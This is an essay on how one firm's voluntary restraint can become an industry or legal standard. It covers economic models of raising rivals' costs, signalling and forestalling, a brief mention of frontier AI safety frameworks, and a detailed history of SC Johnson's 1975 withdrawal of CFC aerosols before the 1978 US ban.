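# Historical cases where one firm's self-restraint became an industry or legal standard

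## What it means for one firm's restraint to become a standard

Unilateral restraint is a costly limit that one firm places on itself before any law or agreement requires it. A few cases are well known. An aerosol maker gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone) while they were still legal, and a chemical company later promised to stop producing them. A carmaker let competitors use its seatbelt patent. An oil company broke with its industry on climate change, and large retailers promised to buy certified timber and fish. These cases are usually described as one firm moving first and the rest following.

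Braithwaite and Drahos (1999) support that account in *Ratcheting Up and Driving Down Global Regulatory Standards*, which draws on interviews with 500 people who had helped build global regulatory regimes. They found that law follows a new standard of business practice around the world more often than practice follows law. In their view, lead firms that raise standards matter more than legal minimums for the laggards, which are largely unenforceable. Safety and environmental rules rose more often than they fell, while the reverse was true of most economic regulation. Their finding that practice more often came before law does not establish that the practice caused the law.

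Three developments have led people to ask whether one firm's restraint can become a standard among frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards, in 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to the research centre GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has since loosened its own pledge to delay dangerous development, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026).

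### Three links that can each fail

The short account contains three separate claims. The leader, meaning the firm that restrained itself first, made a real sacrifice. Its rivals imitated it, meaning they took up the practice without any law forcing them to. Somebody codified the practice by writing it into a law, a treaty or a formal private standard.

It is hard to check how much a firm's restraint costs it. A firm may drop a product whose sales are already collapsing, or have a profitable substitute (a product or method that does the same job without the harm) ready to sell. It then gives up much less than an outsider would think. Some voluntary improvements even save money. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Lyon, 2003) describes how Dow Chemical worked with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to find cost-effective ways of cutting toxic emissions at its plant in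 Midland, Michigan. Emissions fell by 37 percent and Dow saved $5.6 million a year, so the project hardly counts as restraint.

The practice had been proven to save money, but that was not enough to bring imitators forward. The environmental group later contacted 65 other firms about similar projects, and none accepted. These firms were turning down a joint project with campaigners, however, and some may have made the same cuts privately. Lyon concludes that savings and green customers explain only a modest part of what firms do voluntarily, and that the chance to influence regulation makes such conduct profitable.

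In *Why do firms imitate each other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) sort theories of business imitation into two groups. In the first, firms follow a competitor because they think it is better informed. In the second, they follow to keep level with it or to soften the competition between them. Both motives are weaker when restraint means giving up profit. A rival has reason to follow if it believes the leader has seen private evidence of a hazard or of lawsuits to come, but it learns nothing from a move it attributes to conscience or publicity. Keeping level is also a poor reason to give up a profitable product, because a firm that continues selling picks up the customers the leader turned away. Economists call such a firm a free rider because it benefits from others' restraint without bearing the cost.

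The law can turn one firm's practice into a standard almost automatically. Under the US rules on hazardous air pollutants (*40 CFR 63.51*), the emission limit for a new source must be at least as strict as what the best controlled similar source achieves in practice. One clean plant can therefore set the minimum standard for later plants of its type, whatever its owner's motive and even if no competitor has copied it. Braithwaite and Drahos describe a related German approach, in which regulators look at the best available technology, require a result that inferior technology cannot reach, and leave firms free to find a cheaper way to achieve it. Where no such formula exists, someone has to persuade a legislature or an agency to make the practice mandatory, and that can fail even when the whole industry already follows it.

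Wide imitation of one firm's restraint may prevent that restraint from becoming law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom create demand for environmental regulation. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Firms that restrain themselves in order to prevent regulation are forestalling. It is less certain how far the finding applies to real lawmaking, because the experiments recorded people's responses to voluntary programmes rather than votes in a legislature.

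### Giving up, giving away and buying selectively

The famous episodes also mix three acts that have little in common except that nobody ordered them.

When a firm gives up a harmful product, it bears the cost alone, while the public benefits and competitors gain its customers. In the market, other firms follow only if they have an acceptable substitute. The change has a better chance of spreading through law because, as Lyon explains, a firm that stops voluntarily gives regulators evidence that stopping costs less than they had expected. Regulators can then reason that a law could make other firms stop too, at modest expense. Politicians may find this evidence more credible than anything the firm could tell them through lobbyists. A withdrawal can also split the industry's opposition to regulation. Braithwaite and Drahos attribute early American action on CFCs to such a split, in which the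 largest producer expected to profit from the replacements.

A firm that gives away a protective invention forgoes licence fees and an exclusive selling point, but a rival that adopts the design loses no sales by doing so and gets a safer product. Free riding, the main obstacle when a firm withdraws a product, is the purpose of giving an invention away. The expense of building the device in can still hold back adoption, as can customers who don't want to pay for it or can't be bothered to use it. Laws then serve to make manufacturers fit the device or make people use it, rather than to even out a large sacrifice between firms. It is also hard to tell whether opening a patent caused the design to spread, because competitors might have designed their way around a closed one.

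A promise to buy only from approved suppliers can put strong pressure on firms that need the leader's business, but it mostly leaves the leader's direct competitors alone. Braithwaite and Drahos trace much of the power of ISO 9000, an international family of quality-management standards, to large purchasers such as corporations and defence departments, which could tell their purchasing divisions to deal only with independently certified firms. They also describe a case from shipping, where treaty obligations on states to prosecute ships that spilled oil had achieved nothing. But insurers would not cover unclassified ships, and classification societies, which certify ships, would not classify tankers without spill-prevention equipment. Compliance with the equipment rules reached 98 percent. Those rules came from an intergovernmental body, so the case is evidence for the force of commercial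 dependence, not for voluntary restraint.

That force disappears when a supplier can sell to somebody else. A sourcing pledge also needs a certification standard, a set of private rules, checked by auditors, that a product must meet to carry a label. Such pledges therefore tend to lead to private rules and may never lead to a statute. The article *Private Global Business Regulation* reports that activists have targeted highly visible firms, many of which adopted voluntary standards to protect their brands or to avoid further regulation. If so, pledges should be more common among well-known companies than among those shoppers have never heard of.

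An opened patent is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when a firm gives up a product, because the patent holder's rivals only had to accept something useful.

### Did the leader cause the rule?

Even if all three links hold, so that the leader made a sacrifice, its rivals did the same and a law followed, the leader may not have caused the rivals' restraint or the law. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Manski (2006) uses a mirror to illustrate the problem. Someone who knows nothing of optics and sees a person and a reflection move together cannot tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both, however long they watch.

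When a leading firm and a regulator act at about the same time, it is also hard to tell what caused what. The firm may have caused the standard by proving it feasible or by lobbying for it. Both may have responded to the same science or public alarm. Or the firm may have expected the rule and acted just before it, in which case the prospect of the rule caused the restraint.

When several firms adopt the same practice, a shared stimulus is often a likely explanation. Braithwaite and Drahos count the thalidomide scandal among dozens of cases in which a disaster led to tighter regulation, and they note that industries also tighten their own rules after disasters, as chemical manufacturers did after the gas leak at Bhopal. Adopting a practice one after another doesn't prove copying either. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared a model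 in which governments learn from one another's experiments with one in which each learns only from its own. The two models produce similar enough patterns that much of the accepted evidence of policies spreading between governments could have come from governments acting independently. Firms that read the same journals and face the same courts could also arrive at the same practice independently.

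Anticipating regulation is common enough to be textbook advice. Michael Porter, in work on competitive advantage quoted by Braithwaite and Drahos, told firms to find places whose regulations foreshadow those elsewhere and to get ahead of the toughest ones. A firm that does this well will look like a moral pioneer at home. It may also be trying to influence the coming rules, and not always to make them stricter. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, model two firms that compete on quality while a government prepares a minimum standard. If the high-quality firm can commit to its quality level before the rule arrives, society is worse off, and the leader does cause the standard in the sense that its early move leads the regulator to set a weaker one.

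The explanations can also be true together. A firm might restrain itself because it expects a rule in five years, and its restraint might bring the rule about in two.

To separate them in a single case, historians and political scientists look for diagnostic evidence, a method they call process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, grades such evidence by how much hangs on it. A hypothesis that fails a "hoop" test is finished, though passing doesn't prove it. A "smoking gun" confirms a hypothesis, though its absence only weakens the case somewhat. A "straw in the wind" shifts the odds a little either way. (A rare "doubly decisive" piece of evidence confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest.)

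Dates can rule out an explanation more easily than they can confirm one. If the leading firm caused the rule, its commitment must have come before officials settled on the rule, which can be years before the rule took effect. If the firm was anticipating a rule, there must already have been some sign of one, such as a draft bill or an agency inquiry. A firm and an agency that both moved within weeks of the same scientific paper look like they were each responding to that paper. It also helps to check countries where no rule was in prospect, because rivals who changed course there were not preparing for one.

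The best evidence is in letters, minutes and memoranda, if anyone kept them. An official's memo that relies on the leader's experience to show that a limit is practicable would be strong evidence that the leader influenced the rule. A board paper from before the announcement that forecasts the rule and estimates the cost of waiting for it would be strong evidence that the firm acted in anticipation. Public statements are weaker evidence, since the firm wants credit and the regulator wants to seem reasonable. Lyon writes that observers "widely credited" DuPont's voluntary phase-out of CFCs with motivating tighter international limits, but that reputation is only suggestive without the documents.

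Sales figures can help show whether restraint cost the leader money and whether rivals imitated it. If sales of the harmful product were falling across the industry before the leader acted, that suggests customers were already wary of it. If rivals' sales of it fell after the leader acted but well before any legal deadline, that fits imitation, or at least preparation for the rule. If they fell only at the deadline, the law caused the drop. If the leader's total sales rose after the announcement, its restraint may not have been a sacrifice.

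### What each kind of evidence can show

No method lets researchers directly observe what would have happened to rivals and regulation if the leading firm had not acted. This is an instance of what Manski calls the selection problem, in which researchers see the outcome of what people did but never the outcome of what they might have done instead. He shows that, without assumptions, the data are always compatible with the action having made no difference. Assumptions let researchers conclude more, but stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible.

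An economic model rests entirely on assumptions, so it can show only that something is possible. Lutz and colleagues show that a leader's early commitment can weaken a rule, while in Lyon's argument about signals, a voluntary move can tighten one. The two results are compatible because they follow from different premises, but neither establishes which effect occurred in a given industry or how often either occurs.

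A case history can establish sequence and, if the right records survive, motive. Only a case history can show that a particular official changed position because of a particular firm. It can't show that the case was typical, and historians tend to study cases that ended in a standard.

Statistical studies estimate average effects across many firms, but firms choose whether to restrain themselves, so those that did probably differed from the others to begin with. Studies usually assume they did not, which Manski considers suspect outside a true experiment. Malhotra and colleagues avoid this problem by running experiments, but they study reactions to voluntary programmes rather than the passage of laws. An average effect can also be near zero even if one firm in fifty changes its industry.

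The best way to learn which conditions matter is to compare successful attempts with failed ones. If leaders who had a cheap substitute failed as often as leaders who had none, the substitute cannot explain the successes, however prominent it is in them. Because the cases are few and differ in many ways, such comparisons are better at ruling out conditions than at proving that the remaining ones matter.

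## Theory of why a self-restrained firm may want its rivals bound

A firm that gives up a profitable practice on its own raises its costs while its rivals' costs stay the same. A law that makes the rivals follow would remove that disadvantage and might leave the firm better off than before. Economists have modelled this motive since the early 1980s. They have also modelled a nearly opposite motive, in which firms restrain themselves to prevent a law.

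### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a large firm would often do better to raise its competitors' costs than to sell below cost until they leave the market, as in the usual account of predation. In a price war, the large firm loses money now in the hope of a monopoly later, and it loses more than its smaller rival. When a rival's costs rise, the rival cuts its output quickly, so the large firm gains at once, even if the rival stays in business. Their examples include an industry-wide wage contract, which raises costs more for labour-intensive small firms than for mechanised large ones, and a mandatory product standard, which can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

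Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. A measure that raises everyone's costs is profitable for the dominant firm if, at its original output, the price rises by more than the firm's average cost does. If buyers will pay almost anything for the product, the price rises by the full increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). If buyers stop buying at the slightest price increase, the price can't rise and the dominant firm gains nothing.

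Between those extremes, the price rises by the increase in the fringe's marginal cost divided by 1 + ε/[(1 − σ)ε_s], where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and ε_s measures how strongly fringe firms respond. If σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and ε_s = 1, the divisor is 2, so the dominant firm gains only if its average cost rises by less than half as much as the fringe's marginal cost.

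### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit given the other's output, which economists call Cournot competition.

If the leader has unit cost c₁ and the rival c₂, the leader's profit is (100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁)q₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. The leader's best output is (100 − q₂ − c₁)/2, and the rival's follows the same rule. Solving the two equations gives q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3. Each firm's profit per unit equals its output, so its total profit is the square of its output.

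| Case | Unit costs (leader, rival) | Outputs (leader, rival) | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 40, 40 | 20, 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Leader alone restrains itself | 46, 40 | 16, 22 | 62 | 256 | 484 |
| Law costs both firms 6 | 46, 46 | 18, 18 | 64 | 324 | 324 |
| Law costs leader 6, rival 18 | 46, 58 | 22, 10 | 68 | 484 | 100 |

When only the leader restrains itself, it loses 144 and its rival gains 84. The rival also sells two more units made the harmful way, which undoes a tenth of the good the leader did.

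A law makes the leader better off than it was at the start only if the rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as the leader's. If the leader's unit cost rises by a and the rival's by b, the leader's output becomes (60 − 2a + b)/3, which exceeds the original 20 only when b is greater than 2a. If the increases are 6 for the leader and 12 for the rival, exactly twice as much, the leader's profit returns to 400. The threshold is lower when there are more rivals and the law raises all their costs equally. It falls to 1.5 times the leader's own increase with three firms in the market, and to about 1.1 times with ten.

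Once the leader has restrained itself, it prefers a law in every case in the table, because the law raises its profit from 256 to either 324 or 484. Even a law that cost the rival only 3 would raise the leader's profit to 289. But restraint followed by a law leaves the leader better off overall only when the law hurts its rival much more than it hurts the leader. A restrained firm that asks for a law may just be trying to recover part of its loss, so its support for the law doesn't prove that it restrained itself for gain.

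Buyers pay 60, 62, 64 and 68 in the four cases, and they pay the most under the law that is best for the leader. Whether the public gains depends on how much harm the law prevents, which these prices don't include.

The example also depends on compliance raising the cost of every unit. Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on such variable costs. Suppose a law instead required each firm to pay a lump sum of 150, perhaps for an audit. Neither firm would change its output, the price would stay at 60 and each would earn 250. The leader would benefit only if the lump sum was large enough to close its rival down.

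### Why a legislature would agree

Legislators need a reason to pass a law that enriches one company at its customers' expense. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, offered an explanation based on his time as a government economist. He joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations and hoped to teach regulators to choose cheaper ones. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose the expensive rules, and some feared he would get rid of them.

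He compared the situation to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them too, because the laws shut down their legal competition.

*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) argues that lasting social regulation needs both Baptists and bootleggers, since neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. The Baptists care about the principle, but the bootleggers care about the details, because they want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not on drinking it. In environmental law, such details include stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and requirements to use a particular technology, which benefit a company that already uses it or holds the patent. The Baptists also help monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

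A leader that has restrained itself can be both Baptist and bootlegger, since it has set a good example and may also stand to gain. On Yandle's account, it would still need allies with no money at stake. His theory is easy to apply too widely. Yandle himself remarks that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once you know the idea. Almost every rule makes money for somebody, so the fact that a company benefited from a rule does not show that it brought the rule about.

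### Innovating to raise the standard

A firm can also influence a standard by making it cheaper to meet. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that announces a standard, waits to see what technology firms develop, and then revises the standard before the firms compete. Innovation encourages the regulator to tighten the standard, which reduces the innovating firm's profit by raising its own costs (the "ratchet" effect) but increases it by raising its rivals' costs.

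A monopolist has no rivals, so the only effect that matters to it is the ratchet, by which its own innovation leads to a tougher rule. In Puller's numerical example, the monopolist does no research, and regulation achieves 83 percent of the possible gain in welfare. With two competing firms, each does almost as much research as it would under a fixed standard, and regulation achieves 99 percent. Neither firm dares to hold back on research, because its rival could innovate and prompt the regulator to set a tougher rule.

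This motive disappears if rivals can copy the technology. When 80 percent of each firm's research benefits the other, both stop innovating. In the worked example, if the leader shared its method and the rival could comply at a cost of 6 instead of 18, the leader's profit under a law would be 324 instead of 484. A firm that opens its patent and then supports a law gives up the advantage that raising rivals' costs is supposed to bring.

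A bigger cost gap does not always help the leader either. In Puller's model, when one firm's compliance costs were slightly higher than the other's, the regulator relaxed the standard to protect competition. When the gap was much larger, it set a very strict standard, even though this drove the higher-cost firm out of the market. When the gap was larger still, it did not regulate. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to his equations and numbers, so the only general conclusion is that a regulator may refuse to give the leader the law it wants.

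### Restraint as a signal

In Puller's model, the regulator knows what compliance costs, but real regulators often don't. A firm's voluntary compliance can therefore serve as evidence that a rule would be cheap to follow. Denicolò's *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008) shows when a government should believe that evidence.

In his model, two firms know whether a clean technology is cheap or expensive, but the government does not. One firm can use the technology more cheaply than the other. In the first period, that firm may adopt the technology voluntarily. The government sees whether it did, then decides whether to require the technology of both firms in the second period.

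The firm will restrain itself only if four conditions hold. It must gain from the law even though its own costs rise, which in the two-firm example again requires its rival's cost to rise by more than twice its own. The law must be worth having if the technology is cheap but not if it is expensive. The government must be too pessimistic about costs to act without new evidence. Finally, the firm must care enough about profits after the law to accept a loss now. Simply announcing that the technology is cheap would not work, because the government knows the firm would gain from the law either way.

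The worked example can show when the signal is believable. Suppose the regulator doesn't know whether restraint costs the leader 6 or 10 per unit, but knows that the rival's cost would be 12 higher. Suppose also the harm justifies a law only if the leader's cost is 6.

- If restraint costs 6, the leader gives up 144 in the first period and gains 84 in the second. It is worth acting if the second period counts for more than 1.7 times the first, because it lasts longer, for instance.
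- If restraint costs 10, the leader gives up about 222 and gains only about 27, so the second period has to count for more than 8.2 times the first.

Between 1.7 and 8.2, only a low-cost leader restrains itself, so the regulator can infer from its restraint that its costs are low. Above 8.2, a high-cost leader may be tempted to restrain itself too, to make its costs look low. Denicolò shows that the government may then sometimes adopt a law that does more harm than good.

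He gives two possible real examples, DuPont and the oil company Arco, which supported tighter rules that suited technology they had developed. He also calls his conditions restrictive. The assumption that the government knows how much more the law would cost the rival seems especially doubtful. The leader profits only if that gap is large, but the government can't infer the gap from the leader's own low compliance costs. A regulator who took those costs as typical could badly underestimate what the law would cost other firms.

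A later study, *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), applies similar reasoning to scientific evidence. It models when companies seek stricter standards for their own products and describes how they can get these standards by choosing what information to give regulators.

### Restraint that forestalls a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) provides the standard model of forestalling. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, firms lobby against them, and the outcome determines how much more the firms must cut. The firms then compete in the market.

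Voluntary cuts work because they make consumers more content to stay out of politics. Firms use them to forestall political action only when it is moderately hard for consumers to organise. If organising is very hard, consumers pose no threat and the firms do nothing. If it is very easy, keeping consumers out of politics would take such large cuts that the firms don't try.

If consumers lobby anyway, the voluntary cuts reduce the further cuts the law requires, but by less than the amount volunteered. If firms volunteer a cut of 10, the mandate might fall from 30 to 24, for a total cut of 34. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that consumers who choose not to lobby must therefore be better off than if the firms had done nothing and consumers had lobbied. That conclusion includes the money both sides save on lobbying, and it holds only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's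 works. The amount of pollution cut may still be further from the best level for society.

The firms in this model are identical, so it describes an industry acting together better than a single firm leading. A single leader may still find it worthwhile to forestall a law. In the worked example, a strict law that cost both firms 24 per unit would leave each with 144. If the leader could prevent the law by restraining itself alone, at a cost of 6 per unit, it would earn 256. Its rival would earn 484 without restraining itself, so each firm would prefer that the other act.

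Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, treat preventing regulation as a public good for the whole industry. A firm with low compliance costs also has a reason to hide them. Maxwell explains in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that substantial restraint reduces the risk of a law but reveals those low costs, which makes the firm a target for strict enforcement if a law passes anyway.

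In the example, the restrained leader wants the law to require its own practice but nothing stricter. It would welcome a law that made its rival match it (324 instead of 256), but it would fight the strict law, which would cost both firms 24.

### Telling forestalling from signalling

Restraint weakens or prevents a later law if the firm is forestalling and makes the law stricter if the firm is signalling, but the order of events is not enough to tell which the firm was doing. A strict law that follows voluntary restraint may be the result of a signal, but Denicolò points out that the firm may instead have tried to forestall the law and failed, or that the law might have been even stricter without the restraint.

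The firm's position on the law is better evidence. A forestalling firm would prefer no law, while a signalling firm wants one and may lobby for it. But a firm that has tried and failed to forestall a law will also want its rivals bound once it can't reverse its own restraint. The most revealing evidence is therefore what the firm told officials while it could still reverse its restraint and the law could still fail. If it pressed for a binding rule then, and especially if it gave the regulator its cost figures to support a strict one, it was probably signalling. If it offered its restraint as a reason to delay or soften the rule, it was forestalling.

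The intended audience is another clue to whether a firm is trying to forestall a law or send the regulator a signal. To forestall a law, the firm has to satisfy the people who might demand one, such as the voters and activists in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. A signal only has to reach the regulator, so it can work even if the public never hears of it.

### Where the models break

All these results depend on the law covering the firms that matter. In the worked example, suppose a third firm could also produce at 40 per unit, but the law would not cover it and it would have to spend 300 to enter the market. Without the law, it would earn 225 before paying that entry cost, so it stays out. If the law adds 6 per unit to the leader's costs and 18 to the rival's, the third firm would earn 441 before the entry cost, so it enters. The leader's profit then falls from 484 to 225, less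 than it earned by restraining itself alone.

A law that also binds newcomers can benefit the leader by keeping them out. In a second version of Denicolò's model, the leader has the market to itself and a rival is considering entry. With the numbers used here, suppose entry costs 350 and a law costs both firms 6 per unit. Before paying that entry cost, the rival would earn 400 without the law and 324 with it, so it enters only if there is no law. The leader therefore earns 729 as a monopolist under the law instead of 400 as one of two competitors without it, even though the law treats both firms equally. The rule that the rival's cost must rise twice as much as the leader's applies only when both firms will be in the market with or without the law.

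Foreign rivals already in the market cause the same problem as an unregulated newcomer. With three firms producing at a unit cost of 40, each earns 225. If a national law raises unit costs by 6 for the leader and 18 for its domestic rival but leaves the foreign firm's unchanged, the leader still earns 225, while the foreign firm's profit nearly doubles to 441. A law that covers everything sold in the country, wherever it was made, solves this problem in the home market but not in export markets.

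Harms that are hard to observe also undermine the models. A rival that can break the law unnoticed keeps its cost at 40, and the leader again earns only 256 despite the law. Partial enforcement may not be enough either. If compliance would cost the rival 18 per unit but it expects to pay only 8 in fines, it will break the law, and the leader will earn about 348, still less than it earned at the start.

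Signalling and forestalling also need an audience that can check what the firm has done. If a regulator can't tell whether the leader has changed its practice, the leader's conduct is no more informative than an announcement. Firms can also try to head off a law by claiming restraint they don't practise if the public can't check the claim.

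## SC Johnson's 1975 withdrawal of CFC aerosols and the 1978 US ban

An aerosol can needs a propellant, a gas under pressure that drives the product out through the valve. Many sprays of the early 1970s used CFC-11 and CFC-12, compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that DuPont sold as Freon. According to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, they kept the pressure steady until the can was empty, produced a very fine mist, had no smell and did not burn even when mixed with flammable solvents. They were also unusually inert. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that, as a result, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs and they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so Rowland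 predicted in Science News' *Freon* that a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

### From hypothesis to ban

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans, as recorded in Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). Congress held hearings that year but acted on neither of the two bills before it. Legislators in a dozen states also introduced bills. In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFC aerosols, and New York later chose warning labels instead.

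That same month the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". It estimated that releases at the 1972 rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer. Nobody could confirm this by measurement, because natural variation would hide any loss smaller than 5 to 10 percent. The task force therefore advised that if the National Academy of Sciences, which was studying the question, agreed with its assessment, federal agencies should write rules that could take effect by January 1978.

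On 17 June 1975, Sam Johnson, chief executive of SC Johnson (also known as Johnson Wax), announced that the company had removed CFC propellants from its production lines, effective that day. He explained the decision in full-page newspaper advertisements. The company was the fifth-largest aerosol manufacturer in the United States, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history that draws on Dotto and Schiff's *The Ozone War*, reports that other large consumer brands followed. It does not name them but estimates that the moves put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

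Neither the regulators nor the main supplier immediately followed SC Johnson. In July 1975 the CPSC rejected the NRDC's request, citing insufficient evidence. In 1976 Ward, a DuPont scientist, told the perfume trade in *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report* that there was not yet a good reason to abandon CFC-11 and CFC-12. He calculated that waiting until 1978 would deplete the ozone layer by at most about another 0.1 percent, counting only American aerosols. He compared the effect on one person's ultraviolet exposure to that of moving eight miles south.

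On 13 September 1976 the National Academy confirmed the risk but thought that a delay of up to two years would do little harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates cosmetics, did not wait. On 12 October it announced that it would phase out CFC propellants. The CPSC reversed its position in November. In March 1978 the FDA, the CPSC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) jointly ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978, and manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them on 15 December. Interstate shipment of the remaining stock ended on 15 April 1979.

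### What the withdrawal cost

Probably only a small share of SC Johnson's aerosols in the United States had contained CFCs, though neither the company's own history of the decision, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, nor a company press release (SC Johnson, 2007) gives a figure. The company was best known for household products such as furniture polish, air freshener and insecticide, and the task force found that most household sprays already used other propellants. More than 90 percent of the CFCs in aerosols went into personal products, mainly hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants.

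SC Johnson had also sold water-based aerosols since 1955. The usual alternatives to CFCs were hydrocarbons such as propane and isobutane, which are flammable. This is less of a problem in a spray that is mostly water than in one with a lot of alcohol, so the company was well placed to do without CFCs. Its withdrawal took effect on the day it was announced, which suggests that the company had already converted its American products or had few left to convert.

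The substitute was also cheap. The company's history credits its scientists with finding that propane and isobutane would work, and says the switch saved millions of dollars. But hydrocarbons were not new. Roberts (1983), in *Aerosols and Alternatives*, a thesis sponsored by the company's British subsidiary, describes them as probably the cheapest propellant available and says that aerosol makers had used them for more than twenty years. For these products, the withdrawal was more like Dow's money-saving cuts at Midland than a sacrifice.

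The company gave up more abroad. By its own account, it left the aerosol business in several countries and dropped its British antiperspirants, although they led the market. This account is plausible because the task force identified personal products that need a fine, controlled spray as the hardest to convert. The British market was also valuable. British manufacturers filled 52.5 million cans of deodorant and antiperspirant in 1979 and 79 million in 1982, according to the trade figures in Roberts's thesis.

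The company's accounts give different reasons for its continued use of CFCs in the other countries, which they do not name. The history says that no alternative was available there, while the 2007 release says that some of those countries required CFCs. Evidence from New Zealand supports the claim that the policy was worldwide, but not that it took effect immediately. The Press' *Aerosol changes* (September 1975) reported that the local subsidiary was removing CFCs from all but one of its aerosols and reformulating the last.

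Despite these losses, the company gained a selling point when the whole aerosol market was struggling. Total American aerosol sales, including sprays without CFCs, fell by 5 to 10 percent in 1974, after growing by 10.5 percent in 1972. SC Johnson's advertisement in the *New York Times* promised new labels beginning "Use with confidence" and stating that the can contained no Freon, which a hair-spray maker that depended on CFCs could not claim. The task force had also recommended labels on CFC sprays to avoid unfairly penalising companies that did not use the chemicals.

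None of this proves that Sam Johnson acted for profit. He moved before the science was settled, and by the company's account, another chief executive shouted at him that he would "ruin" the industry. But his company could afford the decision far more easily than one that depended on hair spray sales.

### How much of the fall was SC Johnson's doing

American aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Releases had fallen 41 percent before the federal ban took effect.

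SC Johnson's own cans can explain only a small part of the 211-million-pound drop. Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, reports that about 80 percent of aerosol CFCs were in products under the FDA's authority, somewhat lower than the task force's figure for personal products. Even on Nangle's figure, all the household cleaners, polishes, air fresheners, insecticides and industrial sprays in the country released only about 100 million pounds in 1973. Even if all their manufacturers had given up CFCs, that would account for less than half of the drop. Any larger effect must have come through SC Johnson's influence on other companies and on shoppers.

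A rough estimate from sales figures is that about half of the drop came from people buying fewer aerosols of any kind, and the other half from a shift towards cans without CFCs. Americans bought about 3 billion aerosols in 1973, and CFCs propelled 50 to 60 percent of the cans on sale when the task force reported. When the agencies proposed the ban in 1977, the CPSC put annual sales at 2.4 billion and expected the ban to affect between a third and a half of them. At the midpoints of these ranges, sales of CFC cans fell by 39 percent, from about 1.65 billion to 1 billion, which is close to the fall in releases. If the CFC share had stayed the same, the decline in total sales would have cut sales of CFC cans by only 20 percent.

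Nangle credits consumers with starting the change, because they turned away from aerosols and flooded Congress with letters. Sales were already falling in 1974, before SC Johnson acted, but that decline is weak evidence of worry about ozone, since Molina and Rowland did not publish until June 1974 and the country was in recession. The evidence is better for 1975, when world use of CFCs fell by about 15 percent, a drop *Resources* attributes to bad publicity. The whole decrease took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have fallen by roughly 30 percent. SC Johnson made its announcement almost halfway through that year, and its advertisements were part of the publicity.

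Expected regulation probably explains more of the later shift away from CFCs than of the early one. Manufacturers choosing a propellant in the summer of 1975 knew that a federal task force had suggested limits by January 1978, but also that the CPSC had just refused to act. After October 1976, the only real uncertainty was the date of the ban. A company that changed its formula then may have been preparing for the ban, regardless of SC Johnson's example.

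The best evidence that SC Johnson's example was not enough on its own comes from other countries. The company applied its policy worldwide, yet CFC use did not fall outside the United States in 1975. European competitors could see what SC Johnson had done, but they faced less public alarm and governments that were in no hurry to regulate. The comparison is imperfect, because the company may have had less influence in those markets and its best-known advertisements ran in American newspapers.

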